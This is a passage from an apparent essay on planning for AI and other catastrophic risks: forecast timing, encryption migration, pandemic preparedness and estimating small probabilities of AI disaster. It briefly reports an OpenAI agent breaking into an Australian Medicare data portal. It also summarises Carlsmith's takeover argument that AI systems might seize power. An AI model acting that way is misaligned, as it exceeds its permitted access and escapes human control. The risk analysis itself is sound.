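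Budget cycles can lengthen the delay. If a finance ministry sets budgets every three years, an official who notices the forecast error just after budgets are set may wait almost three years for money.

Lead times can also shrink in an emergency, so four years is not a fixed number. Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, but people were receiving Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. But that speed depended on decades of research done before the emergency.

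### Planning for a date before the median

A plan timed to the median forecast will be late half the time, even if the forecast is unbiased. Suppose the ministry's forecaster is unbiased and gives a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a median of 2032 and a standard deviation of three years. The capability then has a 16% chance of arriving by 2029, so the three-year surprise above could happen even to a good forecaster. The ministry can lower the risk of being late by aiming to be ready earlier, such as by the date at which the forecaster gives the capability a 25% chance of having arrived.

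| Protection ready | Work starts | Chance of being late | Average years without protection | Average years ready before the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 (median) | 2028 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2031 | 2027 | 37% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2030 (25% date) | 2026 | 25% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Early 2028 (10% date) | Early 2024 | 10% | 0.1 | 4.0 |

The averages cover all outcomes, with an early plan counted as zero years without protection and a late plan as zero years of waiting. Planning for the 25% date instead of the median cuts the expected time without protection by almost two-thirds and doubles the expected wait. Moving from the 25% date to the 10% date cuts the expected time without protection by another 0.3 years and adds 1.5 years to the expected wait.

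A ministry deciding in December 2026 has already missed the start dates in the last two rows. With a four-year lead time, it would be ready in 2031 at the earliest, with a 37% chance of being late. To meet the 25% date, it would have to do the work in three years.

Which date to choose depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let e be the cost of a year without protection, h the cost of having the protection ready a year too soon, and q the chance of being late. Putting the work off by a little more saves h, per year of delay, if the danger has not arrived, and costs e if it has. The two balance when q × e = (1 − q) × h, which gives

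q = h / (h + e)

The median is the right target only if a year without protection is exactly as bad as a year of waiting. If it is three times as bad, the right target is the 25% date, and if it is nine times as bad, the 10% date. At fifty times, q is about 2%, and in this example that date passed in 2025, so the ministry should start now. It doesn't have to pay for everything at once, since it can spend in stages and tie the later ones to triggers.

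A planner's choice of quantile can matter more than arguments about the median. On the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the 25% date for AGI (2039) is eleven years before the median. But planning for an early quantile protects against being late only if the forecast is roughly unbiased. If the ministry's forecaster gives a 25% date of 2030 and a median of 2032, but the true median is 2030, a plan timed to the 25% date will be late half the time. The planner should correct the forecast for bias before choosing a quantile.

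### A biosecurity forecast that was soon out of date

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. It asked them when AI would reach certain abilities, and how each ability would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

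One of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the forecast, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it, which made the forecast at least five years too late.

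The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. They expected safeguards to reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models' safety restrictions harder to get round and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

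Suppose a legislature had relied on the experts' dates and timed its screening law for 2030. The ability would then have existed for five years, from 2025 to 2030, before the law took effect. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in five years is 1.5%, and at 1.5% a year it is 7.3%. These five-year figures are rough because the experts gave estimates for 2028 alone. Answering questions about failed experiments is also easier than guiding a novice through real ones, and the higher figure may partly reflect the experts' view that a world with such a model would also have other dangerous AI.

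There is no evidence that this forecast delayed a safeguard. The institute published the correction with the forecast, so anyone who read the study learned that the dates were wrong. If the error did harm, it probably did so through officials who had held the same view for years without anyone surveying them.

### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Encryption has an extra complication, because an attacker can record a message today and read it years later. Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, set out a simple test for this. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. There is a problem if

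x + y > z

An organisation keeps sending messages under the old encryption until it finishes moving to the new encryption, y years from now. The last of those messages must then stay secret for another x years. If an attack can break the old encryption before those x years end, anyone who kept copies of those messages can read them.

*Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) estimated a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. A bank that needed eight years to migrate to quantum-safe encryption, and five more years of secrecy for its existing data, would have had to start thirteen years before the break. If it started in 2015, it would have had three years to spare for a break in 2031 but would have been two years late for one in 2026.

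Mosca was thinking of quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers. In late 2026, AI led to two separate pieces of news about encryption, which are easy to confuse.

On 30 November Anthropic published AI-found results on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The results included a quantum attack that would come closer to breaking those standards if people scaled them up in a certain way. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimated that using the attack on even the smallest current versions would take far more than 2^1000 operations, which no machine could ever perform. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue migrating, because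 a far smaller quantum computer could break the older encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

The other piece of news was a joint statement on 5 December, in which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping the details secret. They don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, but they are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

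By Mosca's inequality, faster migration helps logins a great deal and archives much less. Consider an organisation that would have finished migrating at the end of 2030, about four years from now, but can finish in mid-2027 instead. For records that must stay secret for ten years, x + y (the years of secrecy needed plus the years until migration is finished) falls from 14 to about 10.5. For a login, which only has to be secure when it is used, it falls from 4 to about 0.5. Faster migration does nothing for messages that somebody has already recorded. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, in an advisory of 2 December quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

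American and British officials responded differently to the same discovery. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up at once. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The agencies probably differed more because they were advising different organisations than because they disagreed about the facts. The organisations the NSA was addressing have long-lived secrets, so their x is large, and their enemies are foreign governments, so their z may be small. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expected the threat to stay within "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach.

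Some of the American hurry also came from a deadline the operators already faced on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

The case is evidence that late forecasts delay preparation. Whitehouse said some people had treated the British deadlines as optional, and rejected the excuse that quantum computers able to break encryption "may never turn up". After learning something new, the two AI companies changed their own dates by years, although their systems, staff and replacement standards were much the same as before. However, about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The people who installed it were preparing for quantum computers, but it also protects against weaknesses that AI found first.

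The lattice results are another reason to prepare for a second move, because y starts again if the new standards weaken. CIRG therefore recommends agile systems, in which engineers can replace one encryption scheme quickly without rebuilding the rest. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Agility shortens the next y, which helps even an organisation that can't estimate z.

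### When a better forecast would not have helped

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect and outpace safety measures. They list this as one of five conditions that make AI risks worse. The other four are races between developers, accidents, indifference and failures to coordinate, and any of these can delay protection even when the forecast is right.

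People may also fail to pass on news of something that has already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter rules. A duty to report such incidents within days might have shortened the three-month delay, but a more accurate forecast of AI's abilities would not have. Poor forecasting may still have contributed if officials had no such rule because they thought AI agents were years away from breaking into anything.

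British governments had expected and planned for a pandemic for years before Covid-19, so their inadequate preparation is harder to blame on forecasts. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry, found that they had prepared for influenza and that those plans were inadequate for Covid-19. The inquiry also found that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable", as The National (2024) reported.

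Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Officials had run exercises but had not learned enough from them. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't challenge it enough. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) calls containment one of the first lines of defence, but Britain had no system for testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly.

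Britain had pandemic budgets and programmes but lacked working protection, and planners had badly overestimated their readiness. A year before the pandemic, a government review had praised the country's "world-leading capabilities", according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. An accurate forecast of the year the pandemic would start would have helped little while planners believed the work was done. A full test of the strategy might have helped more, and the inquiry recommends a national exercise at least every three years, with published results.

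The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, and Hallett says only that better preparation might have avoided some of the cost. British planners also forecast the wrong kind of disease. Planners for AI could make the same mistake by building defences against one kind of attack and assuming they will work against the next.

Politicians may have reasons to underprepare even when they believe the forecast. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across more than 3,000 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, including more than $7 within one election cycle.

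Several things may explain why voters reward disaster relief more than prevention. Relief mostly goes to individuals, who notice a payment, while a flood barrier protects everyone at once. The barrier may not be needed until after the president who paid for it has left office, and even then nobody sees the damage it prevented.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that this blames voters unfairly. In the paper's national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and preferred candidates who supported it. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes, which can't show what people think of spending they never hear about. They also cite evidence that state legislators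 wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

The two findings are fairly compatible, because survey respondents are told what a candidate did about prevention and voters often aren't. Politicians get little credit for preparing, whether because voters don't care or because they don't know, and a more accurate forecast changes neither. The $15 figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because it is an average for floods, storms and other disasters that recur often enough for people to have learned which defences work.

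### Waiting for a respectable alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, argues that people will wait for a signal that never comes. He starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each student had acted as they would have alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of the groups. The students in groups stayed calm because they saw that the others looked calm.

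Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people who may already suspect a fire leave without looking foolish. He thinks AGI will have no equivalent, because until very late AI will still fail at some ordinary tasks, experts will still disagree, and anyone who acts will still seem to be overreacting. People also can't count on the builders to raise the alarm, since builders can misjudge how close they are to success, as Wilbur Wright did with flight.

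Events in 2026 partly support this. AI apparently solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but there was still no general agreement about how close AGI is. Some forecasters moved their dates by years because of METR's November report, while others were unconvinced. After the encryption discovery, one government agency issued urgent advice and another left its timetable unchanged.

But some concern has become respectable, and government agencies and technology companies have voiced it without waiting for a disaster. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment. After the NSA's advisory, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, urged everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, told people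 not to underestimate the problem, though he couldn't give them the details.

Encryption was an unusually favourable case. Trusted agencies had confirmed a specific weakness and replacement standards were ready, so organisations that took the warning seriously had to do work that many of them had already planned. AGI has no agreed test or standard remedy. Yudkowsky's claim that concern won't become respectable *in time* therefore looks too strong for particular dangers but still plausible for AGI as a whole. It is also hard to test, because nobody will know how much time there was until AGI arrives.

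### How much delay to blame on underestimation

An estimate of the delay caused by a late forecast should compare what happened with what the same organisation would have done if it had known the right date. Suppose the ministry finishes its hospital defence a year behind schedule, in 2033, four years after the capability arrived. With the right forecast, it would have started in 2025 and, after the same overrun, finished in 2030. The late forecast caused three of the four years of delay, and poor management caused the other.

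That calculation assumes the ministry would have acted on the better forecast. If there was only an even chance that it would have found the money in 2025, the expected saving is a year and a half, and the forecast accounts for less than half of the gap. In a plan like this, the forecast therefore can't have caused more delay than the size of its error. How much it caused depends on whether money, authority and a workable remedy were available.

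Anthropic and OpenAI had all three, which is why new information could change their migration dates by years. It is fair to attribute most of the delay in organisations like these to underestimation. In the biosecurity case, underestimation could explain at most about five years of delay, but nobody has shown that it caused any. The three-month delay in the Medicare case came from late reporting, and Britain's lack of a system for testing and tracing had little to do with anyone's forecast of when a pandemic would come. No study has measured how much delay underestimation causes across many organisations, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that bad forecasts are the main reason the world is unprepared for AI.

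Before paying for better forecasts, a planner can ask an organisation's managers what they would do next month if the danger were expected three years sooner. If they can name a contract they would sign or a team they would hire, the current forecast is probably holding them back. If they would change nothing, they need a budget, a legal power or a tested plan before a better forecast would help.

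## Putting a probability on an unlikely AI disaster

A planner who knows when AI could do serious harm still needs to know how likely the harm is. The worst outcomes usually have small probabilities, which are hard to estimate accurately. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and someone who gives it 0.1% both expect it not to happen, but the 1% estimate justifies about ten times as much spending on prevention.

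### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group of past cases known as a reference class. AI has never killed a large share of humanity, so analysts have borrowed other reference classes, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these involved machines that could outthink people, and nobody has a good way to choose which reference class to use.

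Checking an estimate afterwards is no easier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none of them happens. If the true chance of each was 1%, there was only a 5% chance that none would happen, but if it was 0.1%, there was a 74% chance. The result would therefore be good evidence that the forecaster's figure was too high. But learning even this much takes hundreds of forecasts, and a forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can be checked only once.

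Ordinary accuracy scores are even less help. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, you would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and about a trillion with the Brier score. The totals are this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. About 1,000 of those would have to concern events with a true chance below 1%, whereas the whole Existential Risk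 Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions.

The logarithmic score also penalizes errors unequally. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report high figures. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. This bias is less serious than it seems, because the average is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

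### What the 2022 tournament estimated

The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for disasters caused by AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
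| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Presumably they thought some people would survive almost any nuclear war.

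Estimates vary widely within each group, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed its views much during four months of argument, even though participants were rewarded for persuading others.

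The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Those worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Working together closed only about one percentage point of that gap, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of severe harms, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how soon the harm would come and which harms count.

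The choice of participants may have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey recalls that he didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

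Wording may matter even more. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among people used to working with probabilities, but nobody in the discussion knew how much smaller.

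### Whom to trust

Forecasting accuracy so far gives little help in choosing between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

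One group may be more likely than the other to be right about 2100, but their short-run scores can't show which. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this kind of contest suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, hoping that people who did this well would also be more accurate about the future. Those people gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the best fifth, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters did better than the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they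 may have known.

Planners can learn more from the reasons behind an estimate than from the forecaster's reputation. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So the superforecasters' original estimate was low partly because they doubted AGI would come soon. AI has since progressed faster than they expected, and the superforecasters on the institute's newer panel expect AGI around 2047 if it comes this century. By the 2022 superforecasters' own reasoning, their original estimate should probably move towards 1%, unless they have also become more confident that people can control such a system.

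Averaging the two estimates is reasonable for anyone who still can't decide between them. Equal weight on the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% gives 1.7%, and giving the superforecasters three times as much weight still gives 1%. Because the experts' figure is so much larger, a planner would have to be very sure they were wrong to get a result near 0.4%.

### The case against using such numbers

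Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use any of these figures. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgment, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For car accidents, choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, a difference an insurer can tolerate. Political forecasters use looser comparisons. In 2015, they could treat a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, but they think human extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the record that no one can estimate its probability from past cases.

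Astronomers can use deduction to estimate how often large asteroids strike, although nobody has seen such an impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the steady relation between size and frequency. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it must match the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

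Other researchers have tried to reason in steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070 and, if they do, an 80% chance of strong incentives to use them. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some systems would seize power in ways that do great damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth. Multiplying these gives about 14%. The result follows from the inputs, but each input is a judgment, and changing the 40% to 4% lowers the result to 1.4%. The advantage of this method is that critics can identify which estimate they disagree with.

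That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Estimates from outside the tournament range from 0.0005% to at least 20%, the figure given by the worried group in the institute's follow-up, although they cover different dates and outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that other biases could push estimates down, but set those aside because they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI. A planner has no reason to ignore those biases, since forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities so often.

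The main reply is that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to act, and its action implies an estimate. If a ministry cares only about expected cost and turns down a $50 million safeguard that would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is acting as though the chance of the disaster were below 0.05%. One of the essay's readers made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. When an official called her own 15% estimate of doom optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times too high to be called that, which implies that an optimistic estimate would be near 0.015%.

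The reply has a limit, because the same arithmetic gives an implied probability for an alien invasion, and a ministry should not hire staff to refine that figure. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against precise figures than against estimating at all. If a law makes sense at a probability of 3% but not at 0.4%, the case for it is very weak, since nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth. An estimate is still useful as a record of what a planner believes and why, as long as its range is as wide as the disagreement.

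### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Some low figures come from a calculation instead of a poll, and these have a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. To get the whole risk, one has to add the cases in which it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

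Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance that an AI system running a chemical plant will poison the nearby town. If there is a 1% chance that their analysis is flawed, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = about 0.000011

or eleven in a million. About nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the engineers made a mistake.

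A 1% estimate for the chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know that lives depend on the arithmetic.

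Ord and colleagues look for flaws separately in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth from its heat, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay adds heat. In the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so a bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15. A spacecraft sent to Mars was lost in 1999 because a calculation mixed imperial and metric units.

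Their main example is the fear that a particle collider in New York State might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could consume the Earth. Physicists had put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The safety argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found the collider safe, and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

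When a calculated risk is moderate, a flaw in the calculation could just as easily mean the true risk is lower as higher. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. Ord and colleagues also answer the worry that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They argue that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

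The correction also shrinks when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. If the chemical plant's engineers had a second independent argument, also with a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1 in 10,000, and the total risk would fall from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million.

The weakest part of the method is the risk assumed if the argument fails, which is almost always a guess. In the chemical plant example, changing that guess from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the total risk to about one in a thousand, while changing it to one in 100,000 lowers the total to 1.1 in a million. The formula is therefore more useful for spotting unjustified confidence than for estimating the risk.

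A small chance of error hardly affects the tournament's estimates for 2100, because they are already fairly large. It matters much more for the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction by 2030, which is one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that they badly misjudged AI, and the experts' 0.02% would then be right, the combined estimate is about 21 in a million. That risk is still very small, but it is about 21 times the published estimate.

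### Pricing imagined disasters

People can assign a probability only to disasters that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to think of more of them and attach numbers to each. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. The aim is to identify events in the third group before they happen.

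The proposal builds on a real American exercise. To prepare for terrorism claims, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb went off at a named street corner in Atlanta and spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium about ten kilometres downwind. For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and its cost. The agency would then combine the figures, publish them with the story and start on another one. Keeping the groups apart is important, probably because people who have spent weeks on a story come to find it likely.

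Insurers already use the simplest version of the model. Disasters occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss Z, so the expected loss over t years is λ × t × the average of Z. Suppose the underwriters give these hypothetical figures, and only the port closure has ever happened.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack closes several ports | 1 in 200 | $4 billion | $20 million |
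| AI-assisted attack shuts down a national grid | 1 in 1,000 | $60 billion | $60 million |
| AI helps someone release an engineered pathogen | 1 in 20,000 | $2 trillion | $100 million |

An analyst who relied only on history would report an expected loss of $20 million a year, but including the imagined disasters would raise it to $180 million. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to calm people as well as alarm them, because a frightening story often looks less likely once someone spells out every step. If a plot has four steps, each with a 10% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the whole plot has a one-in-10,000 chance.

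The more detailed a story is, the less likely it is to happen exactly as written. The bomb in the Atlanta scenario might instead go off in Chicago, or on a different day. Underwriters therefore have to price the whole range of similar attacks without counting any attack twice.

A more serious limit is that underwriters have no claims records for AI catastrophes. In the terrorism exercise, insurers were asked for their losses, which they could work out from their own policies, but not how likely the bomb was. Underwriters, like everyone else, have no reference class for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, so it can't treat extinction as an infinite loss. The simple version assumes that one disaster doesn't make another more likely.

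Carpenter and colleagues also assume that nobody forgets a possible disaster once someone has imagined and recorded it. But organisations can remember a possible disaster and still prepare as though it were impossible.

### How a small figure became zero at Fukushima

In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Pacific coast, including off Fukushima. It put the chance over thirty years at about 20% for the whole stretch and about 6% for any particular part. In 2008 TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, made a trial calculation which showed that such an earthquake would produce a tsunami of 8.4 to 15.7 metres (Japan Press Weekly, 2011). The plant could withstand only 5.7 metres. TEPCO said it needed to check the calculation's accuracy, and did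 not raise the plant's defences.

On 7 March 2011 the company explained its figures to the nuclear regulator. Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO had good reasons to doubt the 2002 warning. According to TEPCO, Fukushima Prefecture's own tsunami estimate was no higher than the one the company already used. TEPCO (2011) also noted in its timeline that a survey for traces of a great tsunami in 869 found no sediment from it in the south of the prefecture. These doubts were a reason to lower the probability of the disaster, but TEPCO left its defences as they would have been if the probability were zero. Even a manager who gave the warning only a one-in-four chance of being right should have put the risk at about 1.5% over thirty years, which is high for a nuclear accident.

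A sea wall has one height, so engineers either design for the larger wave or they don't. During the three years that the larger wave was under study, the company in effect treated the risk as zero without having to say so. AI companies could easily do the same by releasing a model while they look into a worrying but inconclusive safety test.

Acting on the estimate might not have saved the plant. The Supreme Court of Japan found no proof that the government would have prevented the accident by ordering protection based on the 2002 warning. The real earthquake was far stronger than the one in the warning, and a wall built for the predicted wave might not have stopped the actual one. But the ruling was about the government's legal liability and doesn't make ignoring the estimate a good decision. Protecting the backup generators from flooding, for example, might have helped against a wave of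 either size.

### What a usable estimate contains

An estimate is easier to use, and harder to ignore, if it states the event, the period, the range, the reasons and the evidence that would change it. An energy ministry's entry for an attack on its grid might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI-assisted attack leaves at least a million homes without power for two weeks |
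| Period | 2027 to 2036, assuming no new defences |
| Range | 1% to 6%, with 3% (about 1 in 33) for calculations |
| Reasons | Rapid progress on hacking tests; old control software; no such attack so far |
| What would change it | Raise to 6% if AI agents take over a replica of the control room in a test; lower to 1% if they fail after the software is replaced |

The words "assuming no new defences" prevent a circular argument. If astronomers were certain that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could estimate the risk of an impact as near zero, and a finance minister could then use that estimate to justify cancelling the deflection programme. This baseline is harder to define for AI because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so the entry should list the safeguards assumed to be in place.

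Giving the figure both as a percentage and as odds guards against the wording effect seen in the public survey. The ministry should also set a date by which it will act on the existing estimate, even if the studies are unfinished. In 2008, TEPCO had a calculation, a range and a list of open questions, but it had not set such a date.

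## Rules for weighing an unlikely disaster against likelier outcomes

In early 1939, soon after he heard that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons, Leo Szilard asked the Columbia University physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Enrico Fermi that the splitting atoms might release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, which would make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep this from the Germans. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that such a chance isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

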